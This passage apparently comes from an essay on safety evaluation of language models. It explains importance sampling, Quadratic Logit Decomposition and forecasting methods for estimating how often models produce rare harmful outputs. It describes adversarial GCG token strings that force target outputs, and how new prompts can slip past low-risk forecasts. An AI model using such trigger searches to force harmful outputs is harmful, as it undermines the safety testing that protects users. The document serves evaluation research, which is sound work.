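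Their most successful approach was importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different source, Q, that makes the target much more common, then corrects for the change of source. Each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x), its probability under D divided by its probability under Q, and every other input counts as zero. The estimate is the average of these values. Suppose 10% of the inputs from Q produce the target, and each of those is a millionth as likely under D as under Q. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million.

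One version of this method uses GCG's gradients to find promising inputs, so the same tools can serve both kinds of test. An attack succeeds completely if a string of odd tokens forces the target, but because of the correction, that string adds almost nothing to the estimate if ordinary users would never type it.

Estimating the probability of an output can also be easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate. It is about one in 2²⁵⁶, because the codes behave like random numbers.

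"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" also tests methods that don't need to find a trigger. One of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity on n ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts in all n² ways. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records. The method estimates the target's probability as the share of these records that would produce it. This assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

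In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest targets and then estimates their probability as zero. That is the worst kind of error for a safety test. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know.

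Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on internal activity, and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event can be six steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, the method keeps the records that came closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. It beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition could win when underestimates counted for much more, because its estimates tend to be too high. All of this work has so far used very small models and single-token targets.

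### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a few hundred test questions how harmful the model's response would be to the worst of tens of thousands of questions. They tested full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. One measure was the probability that it would produce a specific sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information.

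This test uses a fixed sentence for convenience. Computing the sentence's probability takes a single run of the model, while estimating how often the model gives any useful instructions takes many sampled answers. But a model can give the same information in other words, so the probability of one sentence can understate the risk. The researchers also measured the probability of a key word in the sentence and checked sampled answers for that word.

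They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. In an invented example, the most dangerous question in 100 has a probability of 0.0001, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.001. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, the most dangerous question in 100,000 will have a probability of about 0.02. A developer could then expect a failure that did not appear in any of the 1,000 test answers.

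Jones, Tong and colleagues made such forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

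The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. A person who invents a new kind of prompt, or runs a search such as GCG, breaks that assumption. So even when the forecast is low, there may be a prompt that forces the sentence every time.
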